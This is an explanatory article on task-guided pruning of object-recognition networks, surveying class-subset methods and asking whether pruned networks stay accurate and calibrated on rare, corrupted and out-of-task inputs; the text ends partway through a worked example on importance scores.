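# Whether task-guided pruning keeps object-recognition networks reliable on safety-relevant inputs

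## What is task-guided pruning, and what would it mean to preserve reliability?

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network so that it needs less memory and computation. Engineers use it when a network trained on large computers has to run in a camera, a car or a small satellite. In task-guided pruning, the choice of what to keep depends on a stated task. For example, a network that learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object can lose the parts that a particular device doesn't need. Research on pruning goes back to 1988, and *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) counts more than three thousand papers on it from 2020 to 2024. Most pruning methods aim for accuracy and speed on ordinary test images. Where people's safety depends on the device, engineers also need to know how the smaller network behaves on unusual images.

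### From image to class probabilities

A convolutional classifier turns an image into a score for each class it has learned. Its adjustable numbers are called weights. In the early layers, the weights form filters, small blocks of numbers that slide across the image and respond at each position to a local pattern such as an edge. Each filter's responses form a grid called a channel, and each number in the grid is an activation. Filters in the next layer take in all these channels, so they can respond to larger and more complex patterns.

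VGG-19, an older classifier that still serves in pruning experiments, has 16 convolutional layers. The first holds 64 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights for each of the image's three colour channels plus one constant, or 64 × 28 = 1,792 numbers in all. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron (a unit that yields one activation) receives every output of the layer before. The last layer has one neuron for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its outputs are the logits, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

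$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes produces logits of 5 for "deer", 2 for "car" and 1 for "person". Softmax converts these to 94%, 5% and 2% after rounding, so the network's answer is "deer" with 94% confidence. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that answers with this confidence are right 94% of the time.

### Score, remove, retrain

Pruning a trained network usually takes three steps, as described in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein, 2024). The method first gives each weight, filter or neuron an importance score. Some scores depend only on the weights, such as how far they are from zero, while others depend on how the network responds to a scoring set of images. The method then removes the lowest-ranked parts until it reaches a chosen pruning ratio. Finally,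 engineers retrain the network so that the remaining weights can make up for the removed parts. Mitra and colleagues trained their original networks for 160 passes through the data and the pruned ones for another 40. Some methods skip the retraining, and others repeat the cycle many times.

Pruning can remove single weights or whole structures. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, regardless of their position. Cheng and colleagues formulate this as minimising the network's error on the data while keeping at most *k* weights nonzero. The remaining weights are scattered irregularly through tables of the same size as before. An ordinary graphics processor must either multiply the zeros too or look up where the nonzero weights are, which makes its memory accesses irregular. *PQuantML* (2026) attributes the small speedup from scattered zeros to these irregular accesses.

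Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels or neurons. Removing one of the 64 filters in VGG-19's first layer removes its 28 parameters and its output channel. Each of the 64 filters in the second layer then loses the nine weights it applied to that channel, another 576 in total. The resulting network is smaller and has no gaps in its weights, and *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) points out that standard matrix libraries can run it faster on standard hardware. But removing whole filters is less precise than removing individual weights, because a filter that scores low overall may still contain connections that matter. Structured pruning therefore tends to lose more accuracy at the same pruning ratio.

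The rule that only structured pruning speeds up networks on ordinary hardware has exceptions. *SPRUNN* (2026) notes that unstructured pruning can bring a real speedup at high pruning ratios. According to *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"* (2023), unstructured pruning has also proved useful on ordinary central processors and custom chips. Semi-structured pruning is a compromise that sets at least two weights in every group of four to zero. Some NVIDIA graphics processors have circuits for this pattern.

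A pruning ratio is hard to interpret unless we know what it is a share of. In *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components*, Formica, Bombarda and colleagues (2026) pruned neurons from the first two fully connected layers of VGG-19. These layers and their links to the third hold 86% of the network's 143.7 million parameters, but the convolutional layers do more than 99% of the arithmetic. Removing 72% of all parameters shrank the file from 575 to 160 megabytes but cut the time per image by only 19%. The reduction in file size matters more than the gain in speed for a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a small computer with 512 megabytes of memory that has flown on small satellites.

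### Who decides what the network needs

General pruning is meant to preserve a network's performance on everything it was trained to recognise. Mitra and colleagues, for example, trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs, then pruned the networks and tested them on the same ten classes.

Task-guided pruning tailors a network to a narrower task. In the most common form, class-subset pruning, that task is to recognize only a chosen list of classes. An early example is *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018), which kept 52 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen to match the 20 everyday categories of another benchmark. Later work uses the name goal-driven pruning for a version that needs no retraining. *Goal driven network pruning for object recognition* (2021) proposes this version as a fast alternative to training a small network from scratch.

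The demand can also come from a larger system that contains the network, such as a vehicle, whose requirements depend on where it is. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TSLA*, list requirements for one driving computer. On rural roads, it must distinguish two classes, road and not road, at 30 frames a second from one camera. For parking, it must distinguish seven classes at 15 frames a second from four cameras, with less computation available. *TSLA* meets these requirements by resizing the network's design rather than by pruning, but a pruning method could start from the same list. Formica and colleagues propose pruning to meet such requirements. In their example, a pedestrian-avoidance system should keep the neurons that bear on pedestrians and on features such as their direction and speed. Their experiment was simpler and used ten broad classes such as "dog", "car" and "plane", so in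 practice it tested a subset of classes.

Pruning to preserve one of a system's functions can damage another. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model that takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning as text and then plans a path. They scored each part of the model by its effect on the written reasoning and, separately, by its effect on the path. The two rankings largely agreed in the earlier layers of the model's vision-language part and diverged in the later ones. The researchers then removed 24% of all parameters. Pruning by the path score alone modestly raised the average error of the best planned path, from 0.84 to 1.01 metres, but cut the share of acceptable answers to questions about driving scenes from 73% to 37%, about what a model would get by always answering "yes". Pruning by the reasoning score alone nearly doubled the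 path error, to 1.58 metres, and question answering collapsed as well. Keeping the parts that ranked high on either score limited the path error to 0.95 metres and kept the share of acceptable answers at 69%.

Kim and colleagues' model is far larger than an image classifier and does a different job, so the numbers do not transfer to object recognition. The mechanism is more general, because a score protects only what it measures. If the stated task omits something the vehicle depends on, pruning may remove it without lowering the score.

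### Inputs on which errors do harm

A safety-relevant input is one on which a wrong or overconfident answer could lead to harm. Many look ordinary, such as a pedestrian in daylight. The harder ones fall into four main kinds. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods by researchers from carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, discusses all four in some form.

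Rare cases of kept classes are objects that the network should still recognise but has seldom seen, such as a person in carnival costume. Corrupted or shifted images show familiar things under changed conditions, such as fog, blur, sensor noise, or a new camera height. Engineers use the general term distribution shift when the images met in use differ from those used for training and testing. Adversarial images are ones that someone has deliberately altered to cause a wrong answer, often so slightly that a person would not notice. These kinds can overlap, since a person in costume may appear in fog.

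Out-of-task objects belong to none of the classes that the pruned network was meant to keep. Some were also unfamiliar to the original network, while others belong to classes that the original network recognised and class-subset pruning removed. If engineers delete the "deer" output from the three-class example above and leave the other two logits unchanged, softmax divides all the probability between "car" and "person", and the network classifies the same image of a deer as a car with 73% confidence. General pruning does not create this problem by design, because it keeps every output.

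### Measuring whether confidence deserves trust

A vehicle can slow down or hand over control when its classifier is unsure, provided that the stated confidence means something. The usual check is the expected calibration error. It sorts *n* test images into *M* bins by the network's confidence and compares, in each bin $B_m$, the share of right answers with the average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

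Here $|B_m|$ is the number of images in the bin. An invented case with 100 images and three bins shows the calculation.

| Confidence range | Images | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to 0.11, so confidence and success rate differ by 11 percentage points on average. Most of this gap comes from the top bin, where the network gave ten wrong answers at about 95% confidence, high enough that a vehicle would act on them immediately.

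Calibration error has weaknesses that matter for safety. It penalizes too little confidence (the bottom bin) as much as too much. A network that gave the same 63 right answers but stated 63% confidence for every image would have zero calibration error, yet its confidence would give no warning of which answers were wrong. Rare inputs also have little effect on the average. If one image in a thousand shows an unfamiliar object and the network misnames it with near certainty, that image can raise the error by no more than about 0.001. A low calibration error on ordinary test images is therefore weak evidence about safety-relevant ones, for which the error needs to be calculated separately.

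### Three ways to preserve reliability

Preserving reliability may mean that the pruned network is right as often as the original on safety-relevant inputs, that it gives the same answer as the original for each image, or that its confidence is as trustworthy. Studies of pruning in general have already found networks that pass one of these tests and fail another.

Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, pruned a VGG-16 classifier to halve its arithmetic. The original was right on 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the pruned versions on 93.2 to 93.6%. But two common methods, one removing small weights in groups and the other removing channels at random, each followed by extensive retraining, produced networks that agreed with the original on only 93.2% of images, about the same as a separate network trained from scratch (93.0%). With 10,000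 test images, 93.2% agreement leaves about 680 different answers, and at least one of the two networks is wrong on each of those. A method that Chee and colleagues designed to preserve individual answers reached 97.3% agreement. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models, with accuracy barely changing as the pruning ratio rose while the share of changed answers climbed steadily.

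Agreement has the practical advantage of needing no correct labels. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) uses it to find images where the most frequent answer from a group of pruned networks differs from that of unpruned ones. But a pruned network scores higher on agreement when it repeats the original's mistakes than when it corrects them.

A pruned network can stay as well calibrated as the original while its accuracy falls. When Mitra and colleagues pruned ResNet-164, another image classifier, its accuracy on corrupted images began to drop once they had removed about 60% of its channels. Its calibration error on those images stayed similar to the original's or below it, so checking only calibration would have missed the drop. Under the heaviest corruption, accuracy fell from above 90% to below 55% and calibration error rose more than fourfold, with or without pruning.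 A pruned network could therefore match the original on these images and still be unfit for use in a car.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a pruned network raises more false alarms or misses more objects. In the experiment by Formica and colleagues, which kept a subset of classes, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 75.2% as the network shrank. Precision, the share of the network's detections that were correct, barely changed, from 90.7% to 90.1%, but recall, the share of objects present that it found, fell from 77.1% to 68.5%. The smaller network missed more objects, which is worse than false alarms for pedestrian avoidance. The test images were ordinary photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the misses would be on rare or corrupted ones.

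Two of the three tests stop working for out-of-task objects. A pruned network with no "deer" output cannot match the original network's correct answer, and none of its remaining answers would be right. The best it can do is answer with low confidence. Because every answer counts as wrong, the calibration error on a set of such images equals the network's average confidence, which cannot fall below 50% with a softmax over two kept classes.

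## How do methods that prune for chosen classes work?

A network trained on a thousand classes uses some of the same parts to recognise different classes. A filter that responds to wheels, for example, may help with cars, buses and bicycles. A method that keeps only some classes therefore has to find out which parts those classes depend on. Some methods trace importance back from the outputs, and others record which neurons respond to the kept classes. Others estimate how much removing each part would raise the error, or train an on/off switch for every neuron. Names for class-subset pruning in the papers include goal-driven, class-aware, class-specific and personalised pruning. All the methods below are of this kind unless stated otherwise.

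The argument for pruning for chosen classes is that most devices encounter only a few. In *CAP’NN*, Hemmat, San Miguel and Davoodi (2022) examined 600 photos from one social-media user and found that seven classes made up 93% of everything observed. For this user, a network pruned for those seven classes would still encounter other things 7% of the time.

### Tracing importance back from the outputs

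In *Goal driven network pruning for object recognition*, Kaplan and Bulbul prune a network layer by layer, from the output back towards the image. In each layer, they score every neuron's importance and remove the neurons that are worthless for the task. They then pass the scores to the preceding layer and repeat the process. They do not retrain the network afterwards. Kaplan and Bulbul compare the method to top-down attention in human vision, in which a person's goal affects what they notice.

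An invented example shows how the choice of outputs changes the ranking. Suppose that a neuron's score is the sum of its outgoing weights, ignoring their signs, with each weight multiplied by the score of the neuron it leads to:

$$s_i = \sum_j |w_{ij}|\, s_j$$

This example uses a simple rule, and Kaplan and Bulbul's own formula may differ. Three neurons feed the outputs "car", "person" and "deer". Each output starts with a score of 1 if the task needs it and 0 otherwise.

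| Neuron | Weight to "car" | Weight to "person" | Weight to "deer" | Score if the task needs cars and people | Score if it needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

General pruning scores neurons on all three outputs, so it would remove neuron A first. If the network only needs to recognize cars and people, B is the obvious neuron to remove. Any neuron in the previous layer that fed only B then scores zero and is removed too, so removing one neuron near the output can lead to removing others in earlier layers.

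In *NISP*, Yu et al. (2018) had already passed scores back from a network's final responses, but their method is for general pruning and they retrain the network afterwards. Kaplan and Bulbul tested their own method on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They report in their abstract that pruning typically reduced computing units and storage without a significant loss of accuracy, but they give no percentages there.

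Independent evidence suggests that pruning for chosen classes can remove the most weights from the layers near the output. *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (2016) cut AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 1,000 classes to 100 and to 10, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Most of the weights used for the removed classes were in the fully connected layers, near the output. The first convolutional layer shrank less because all classes share the basic features it extracts. A version for ten dog breeds shrank about as much as one for ten random classes, which led to the paper's hypothesis that the number of classes matters more than which ones they are.

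*A Global Approach for Goal-Driven Pruning of Object Recognition Networks* (Akpolat and Bulbul, 2022) continues Kaplan and Bulbul's line of work. In pruning research, "global" usually means ranking units from all layers together. Pruning can then remove a larger share of units from a layer with many unneeded ones, whereas a fixed quota would remove the same share from every layer.

### Recording which neurons respond

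Another kind of evidence is how strongly each filter responds to images of a chosen class. Konyrbaev, Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific CNN size reduction through content-specific pruning*, use it to tailor networks to small drones, which have little power to spare for computing. Each class that a drone may have to recognise counts as one task. The researchers run all the training images of that class through the network and compute each filter's average activation:

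$$r_i^c = \frac{1}{XYN}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{x=1}^{X}\sum_{y=1}^{Y} R_{x,y,i}(I_j^c)$$

Here $I_j^c$ is the *j*-th of *N* images of class *c*, and $R_{x,y,i}$ is the activation of filter *i* at position (*x*, *y*) in an *X* by *Y* grid. The method removes the filters with the lowest averages until it reaches the chosen pruning ratio. When the task is to recognise pedestrians, a filter that responds strongly to buses but hardly at all to pedestrians is among the first removed.

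Konyrbaev and colleagues tested this on VisDrone, a collection of images taken from drones. They cut out each labelled object and resized it to a square, which distorted many of them. They trained three small networks to tell apart ten classes, including pedestrians, bicycles, cars and buses. They pruned 5% to 20% of the filters for one class at a time and tested every pruned network on all ten classes.

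Pruning for a class often failed to help that class. In one network, removing 5% of the filters to favour vans, trucks, two kinds of tricycle or buses raised the accuracy on bicycles to as much as 98%. In other cases, the accuracy on some classes collapsed completely. Konyrbaev and colleagues suggest that their networks were too small to have filters specific to one class, so the method removed much the same filters whichever class they chose. They report that the sets of filters kept for different classes were 80% similar on average. That may be weak evidence, because two networks that each lost a random 10% of their filters would match on 82% of them.

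The highest accuracies in this experiment can also be misleading, because the researchers measured accuracy on each class's images separately. A network that called every object a bus would score 100% on bus images. The researchers interpreted the sudden jumps above 95% as a sign that the network could no longer generalise over its original classes. When they trained on unbalanced data, pruning improved accuracy only for classes with many training images. They suspect that the least active filters tend to be those for classes with little data, which would make the method riskiest for rarely photographed objects.

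The abstract says pruning reduced the network's size, but the experiment didn't measure this. The researchers multiplied the unwanted filters by zero and left them in place. They expect real savings from removing these filters altogether.

Hemmat and colleagues recorded how often a neuron responds rather than how strongly. The networks they pruned set negative activations to zero, so a neuron fires whenever its activation is positive. Its firing rate for a class is the share of that class's images on which it fires. They computed these rates from 200 ImageNet images per class. They pruned only the last six layers of the classifiers VGG-16 and AlexNet, because earlier layers extract features used to recognize most classes.

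The basic variant first marks every neuron whose firing rate for a given class is 0.4 or less. It switches these neurons off and measures the accuracy on every class. If accuracy on any class drops by more than 3%, the method lowers the threshold by 0.025 and tries again. To prune for a list of classes, it removes only the neurons it has marked for every class on the list.

A second variant weights the firing rates by how often the user meets each class. Suppose that a neuron fires on 60% of pedestrian images and 2% of car images, and that a vehicle meets one pedestrian for every nine cars. The weighted rate is then

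$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.078.$$

With a threshold of 0.1, the basic variant keeps this neuron because of the pedestrians, while the weighted variant marks it for removal. When Hemmat and colleagues pruned VGG-16 for five classes, the basic variant left 66% of the parameters on average and the weighted variant left 30%.

How often a vehicle encounters a class does not reliably indicate how much harm a mistake on that class would do. The weighted variant protects rarely encountered classes mainly by requiring that no kept class lose more than 3% accuracy. This limit applies to average accuracy over ordinary images of the class, so a network could meet it and still lose most of its accuracy on a small group of unusual pedestrians.

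### Estimating the cost of each removal

A strong response doesn't prove that a neuron helps the network reach the right answer. Aggarwal, Binici and Mitra (2023), in *CRISP*, instead estimate how much the error on the kept classes would change if a weight became zero. Their estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. They average it over images of the kept classes and multiply the result by the weight itself:

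$$T_w = \left|\, \bar{g}_w \cdot w \,\right|$$

Here $\bar{g}_w$ is the average gradient for weight *w*. A weight of 0.5 with an average gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. A weight of 0.05 with an average gradient of 0.4 scores 0.02, so the method would remove the larger weight first. A different list of kept classes would produce different gradients and therefore a different ranking.

CRISP removes weights at two scales. In the main experiments, it applies semi-structured pruning, which keeps two weights in every group of four. It also divides each layer's table of weights into square blocks, between 16 and 64 weights wide, and adds up the scores in each block. It then deletes low-scoring blocks, taking the same number from every row of blocks so that parallel processors get equal amounts of work. If a share *b* of the blocks remains, and *n* of every *m* weights remain within them, the pruning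 ratio as a share of the layer's weights is

$$1 - b \cdot \frac{n}{m}.$$

Keeping a fifth of the blocks and half of the weights inside them therefore removes 90% of the weights.

Each scale makes up for a weakness of the other. Keeping two of every four weights removes only half of them. Deleting blocks can remove far more, but accuracy suffers once the pruning ratio passes about 80%, since a single block may hold many important weights. CRISP also works in rounds of scoring, pruning and retraining, because one large cut can remove a whole layer. A weight set to zero in one round can return in a later one.

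Aggarwal and colleagues, who developed CRISP, retrained their networks for 50 passes on 256 images per kept class. With ten ImageNet classes, VGG-16 stayed above 95% accuracy while using 44% of the original arithmetic. OCAP, an earlier class-aware method, reached about 80% accuracy with 73% of the arithmetic. CRISP's accuracy fell slightly as the number of kept classes grew. Aggarwal and colleagues also report speedups of up to 14 times, but they simulated these on a chip of their own design, so the speedups do not apply to existing devices.

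### Removing parts that hinder the kept classes

Some neurons help a network recognise the original thousand classes but do harm once only a few remain. For example, a neuron that responds to fur might make the answer "horse" more likely, which leads to errors in a network that only has to recognise dogs. Hemmat and colleagues call such neurons "miseffectual". For each kept class, they find the five classes that the network most often confuses with it, then identify neurons in the last layer before the output that contribute more to those five. They set these neurons' firing rates to zero for the kept class, which makes the neurons more likely to be removed. After they pruned VGG-16 for ten classes in this way, its accuracy on those classes was 2.3% higher than the original network's.

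Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *NuWa*, use training to find harmful neurons in vision transformers, which are networks that cut an image into patches. Each layer first exchanges information between patches, a step called attention, and then processes every patch with a small block of neurons. Wei and colleagues freeze all the weights, attach an on/off switch to each neuron in these blocks, and train only the switches on images of the kept classes. Training does not reward a smaller network, so it should switch off a neuron only if the network does better on the kept classes without it. In DeiT-Base, a transformer with 87 million parameters, this step removed 23% of the arithmetic on average and raised accuracy on the kept classes by about 16 percentage points.

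A small device may need a network smaller still. NuWa then replaces the weight tables for attention with smaller approximations. In the other blocks, it keeps the neurons with the highest average activation on the kept classes and adjusts their outgoing weights to make up for the missing neurons. The adjustment solves a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{W'} \lVert H W^{\top} - H_r W'^{\top} \rVert^2$$

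The table *H* holds the activations of all the neurons in a block on 128 sample images, and $H_r$ holds only those of the remaining neurons. *W* contains the original outgoing weights and *W'* the new ones, which should make the smaller block produce nearly the same output as the larger one. A formula gives the exact solution for *W'*, so this step takes about a second.

NuWa's whole process took four to five minutes of processor time per network, compared with one to five hours for X-Pruner, a method that retrains. Wei and colleagues estimate that producing 500 networks, for 50 tasks on ten types of device, would cost about $59 in rented computing with NuWa and $23,000 with X-Pruner. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, removing 60% of DeiT-Base's arithmetic cut the time per image from 45 to 22 milliseconds.

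### How much of the gain comes from pruning?

The main comparison by Wei and colleagues suggests that a network that becomes both smaller and more accurate has not simply improved. The table below gives accuracy on the kept ImageNet classes, averaged over three random class lists of each length. Pruning removed 60% of the arithmetic from the pruned networks.

| Network | 10 classes kept | 50 classes kept |
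|---|---|---|
| Original DeiT-Base | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| Original, retrained on the kept classes | 97.8% | 94.4% |
| Random removal with retraining | 91.8% | 88.9% |
| NuWa without retraining | 94.2% | 85.8% |
| NuWa with retraining | 97.1% | 92.6% |

Retraining the unpruned network on the kept classes improved it more than any of these pruning methods did. Most of the gain therefore comes from specialising in a few classes, which doesn't require pruning. Keeping ten random classes out of a thousand removes most of the similar pairs that cause mistakes; for example, a network that keeps only one breed of dog can no longer mistake it for another breed.

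Wei and colleagues enforce this by adding −100 to the logits of the unwanted classes. Softmax turns that into a division by about 3 × 10⁴³, so the network can never give those answers, which is practically the same as deleting the "deer" output in the earlier example. Making the same change to the original network would also have prevented many of its mistakes, but the comparison doesn't include that case.

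Retraining also narrows the differences between methods. With 50 classes, random removal with retraining did better than NuWa without retraining. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), which kept 52 ImageNet classes, found little difference between random and score-based removal after retraining.

The choice of test classes can make pruning look easier than it would be in practice. *Fine-Pruning* (2026) personalises a network without gradient-based retraining and keeps only two classes for each simulated user, drawn from those the original network recognised best. Engineers building a pedestrian-avoidance system can't choose their classes that way, and some of the classes they need, such as pedestrians and cyclists, look alike.

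### One module for each class

Instead of pruning again for every new list of classes, one can prepare a small network for each class and combine them as needed. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) extracts a subnetwork for each class by learning which connections to keep and leaving their weights unchanged. Five of these modules, for example, can then form a five-class classifier without retraining. *Routing the Lottery* (2026) develops a related idea, with a separate subnetwork for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

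Modules that work separately may be less accurate when combined. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) reports that combining modules from an earlier method of this kind lowered accuracy by more than 40%. One likely difficulty is that a classifier has to compare scores across classes, but a module trained to recognise only buses has not been trained to produce scores on the same scale as a module for cars.

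Removing unneeded weights could also make a network more reliable. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) points out that developers who reuse a whole network inherit its defects, and proposes finding and removing the weights irrelevant to the new task. This would help with defects in the removed weights, but any defects in the weights that the kept classes depend on would remain.

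### Which inputs have the tests covered?

The table compares the main methods. Size reductions are not directly comparable, because the papers measure shares of different things.

| Method | Scoring data | Unit removed | Retraining | Classes kept | Size reduction | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-driven pruning (Kaplan and Bulbul) | Not given in the abstract | Neurons | None | Those a task needs | No figure in the abstract | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
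| CAP'NN (Hemmat and colleagues) | 200 images per class | Neurons and channels | None | 2 to 10 | About 70% of VGG-16's parameters for 5 classes | ImageNet |
| CRISP (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Images of the kept classes | Single weights and blocks of weights | 50 passes | 1 to 1,000 | Over 90% of weights | ImageNet, CIFAR-100 |
| Response-based pruning (Konyrbaev and colleagues) | All training images of one class | Filters, set to zero | None | 1 at a time, with all 10 outputs left in place | None measured; 5% to 20% of filters set to zero | Objects cut out of VisDrone images |
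| NuWa (Wei and colleagues) | Images of the kept classes | Neurons and parts of the attention step | Optional | 10 to 50 on ImageNet | 60% of DeiT-Base's parameters | ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, COCO |

For every result in the table, the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of images, taken from the standard collections listed in the last column. None of the results comes from shifted images or out-of-task objects. The collections contain some difficult photographs, but the reported averages do not separate them from the rest. The evidence supports only the claim that class-subset pruning can keep or raise accuracy on ordinary images of the kept classes.

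The drone experiment comes closest to testing out-of-task objects, since each network also had to classify objects from nine classes it wasn't pruned for. But each network kept all ten outputs, so it could still give the right answer. Konyrbaev and colleagues also recorded only whether answers were right, so their results don't show whether the networks were confident when they were wrong.

Research on class unlearning, which deletes one class and keeps the others, reports what happens to the deleted class. In *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025), pruning one class out of a ResNet-18 classifier reduced accuracy on that class from 96% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes fell from 94.1% to 90.3%, and brief retraining raised it to 92.5%. Zero accuracy is the goal in unlearning, but it doesn't show how confidently the network misclassifies objects from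 the deleted class.

*Task dependent Deep LDA pruning of neural networks* (2018) describes a method that keeps the parts of a network that best separate the classes of a given task, such as face analysis. It reports removing 98% to 99% of VGG-16's parameters with comparable accuracy, and its abstract describes some of the pruned networks as "more robust". The abstract doesn't specify what they are more robust to, so the claim isn't yet evidence about fog, sensor noise or unfamiliar objects.

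## What do the removal criteria measure, and what can they not see?

The importance score determines which units (filters or neurons) pruning removes, so it also affects how the smaller network behaves on untested images.

### Weight magnitude and mean activation

The simplest score adds up the sizes of a filter's weights, ignoring their signs:

$$s = \sum_i |w_i|$$

A filter's score is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so a filter with the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.9. The reasoning is that small weights produce small activations, which have little effect on later layers. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) tested this score on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. In most layers, removing the lowest-scoring filters reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

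Weight magnitude is calculated without a scoring set, so it gives the same ranking whether a device has to recognise cars or dogs. Engineers can still use it for class-subset pruning, but the network then specialises only through retraining on the chosen classes.

Mean activation, the score Konyrbaev and colleagues used to tailor networks to drones, depends on a scoring set but ignores what later layers do with a unit's response. A filter that responds strongly and equally to every image scores high, although it doesn't help tell the classes apart.

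### The Taylor score

The first-order Taylor score estimates how much the network's loss would change if a unit were removed. The loss is the number that training minimises, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right class. This loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls.

Let *h* be the unit's activation and *C* the loss. Removing the unit sets *h* to zero, which changes the loss by *C*(0) − *C*(*h*). Measuring this change directly takes a separate run through the scoring set for each unit, and VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional filters. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, avoid these runs by treating the loss as a straight line near the current activation. The gradient is the slope of that line. Going from *h* to zero changes the activation by −*h*, so

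$$C(0) \approx C(h) - \frac{\partial C}{\partial h}\,h, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad |C(0) - C(h)| \approx \left|\frac{\partial C}{\partial h}\,h\right|.$$

A single backward pass yields the gradients for all units. The approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss, and because that term grows with the square of *h*, the approximation can be inaccurate for large activations. For a filter, the method averages the product over all positions, takes the absolute value, and then averages over the scoring images. *C* can be any loss, including one computed on adversarial images.

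Dropping the sign before averaging over images is important because positive and negative effects can otherwise cancel. Once training has finished, the gradients average about zero, since otherwise further training could still lower the loss. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, therefore ignored the first-order term and used the curvature. But if removing a unit raises the loss by 0.3 on one image and lowers it by 0.3 on another, the signed average is zero, while the average size of the change is 0.3. Molchanov and colleagues show that if the product is normally distributed across images, its average size is proportional to its standard deviation.

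Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Gradient Flow Utility*, argue that Taylor scores still suffer from this cancellation, and propose taking the absolute value before any averaging. Cheng and colleagues describe the first-order expansion as the most common way to estimate a change in loss. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) points out that the expansion's main drawback for large networks is the computation and memory its gradients require. It also notes that small weights can have a large influence because the parts of a network interact, which is the usual argument for using a Taylor score instead of weight magnitude.

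### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation began as a way to show which parts of an input led to a network's answer. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, turned it into a pruning score. They run a scoring image through the network, give the output for the correct class a relevance of 1, and pass this relevance back layer by layer. If $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the share that neuron *i* receives from neuron *j* in the next layer, the conservation rule requires that

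$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j.$$

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances in every layer add up to 1. In the original use of the method, as in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), they add up to the network's score for the class. Yeom and colleagues start from 1 instead so that images on which the network is unsure count as much as the others.

The conservation rule doesn't specify how to divide the relevance. Yeom and colleagues divide it in proportion to each neuron's positive contribution, which is its activation times its weight:

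$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+}\,R_j$$

The sign $^+$ means that negative values count as zero. If three neurons contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive relevances of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A filter's score is the sum of the relevances across its channel. This score changes with the scoring images, unlike the rule in the earlier example with cars, people and deer, which used only the weights.

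Relevance scores are roughly comparable across layers, unlike raw Taylor scores, because each layer's relevance adds up to the same total. In a VGG-16 network adapted to recognising birds, ranking filters across all layers by raw Taylor score gave a correlation of only 0.14 with their true importance, and rescaling each layer's scores raised this to 0.73. Relevance scores still depend on layer size, because a layer with 512 filters divides the same total among more filters than a layer with 64, so its filters score lower on average. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) continues this work with networks that also locate objects.

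### A unit that the scoring set never activates

An invented network with three units shows how a score can miss something important. It computes the probability that an image shows a car:

$$p = \sigma(2h_1 - h_2 - 2h_3), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The third unit responds to upright figures and counts against "car". The task's car images contain no upright figures, so $h_3 = 0$. A typical car image produces the activations (2, 0.5, 0), and the network gives it a car probability of 97%. The table shows how each method would score the three units on this image.

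| Score | Needs a scoring set | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | No | 2 | 1 | 2 | $h_2$ |
| Mean activation | Yes | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | $h_3$ |
| Taylor score | Yes | 0.117 | 0.015 | 0 | $h_3$ |
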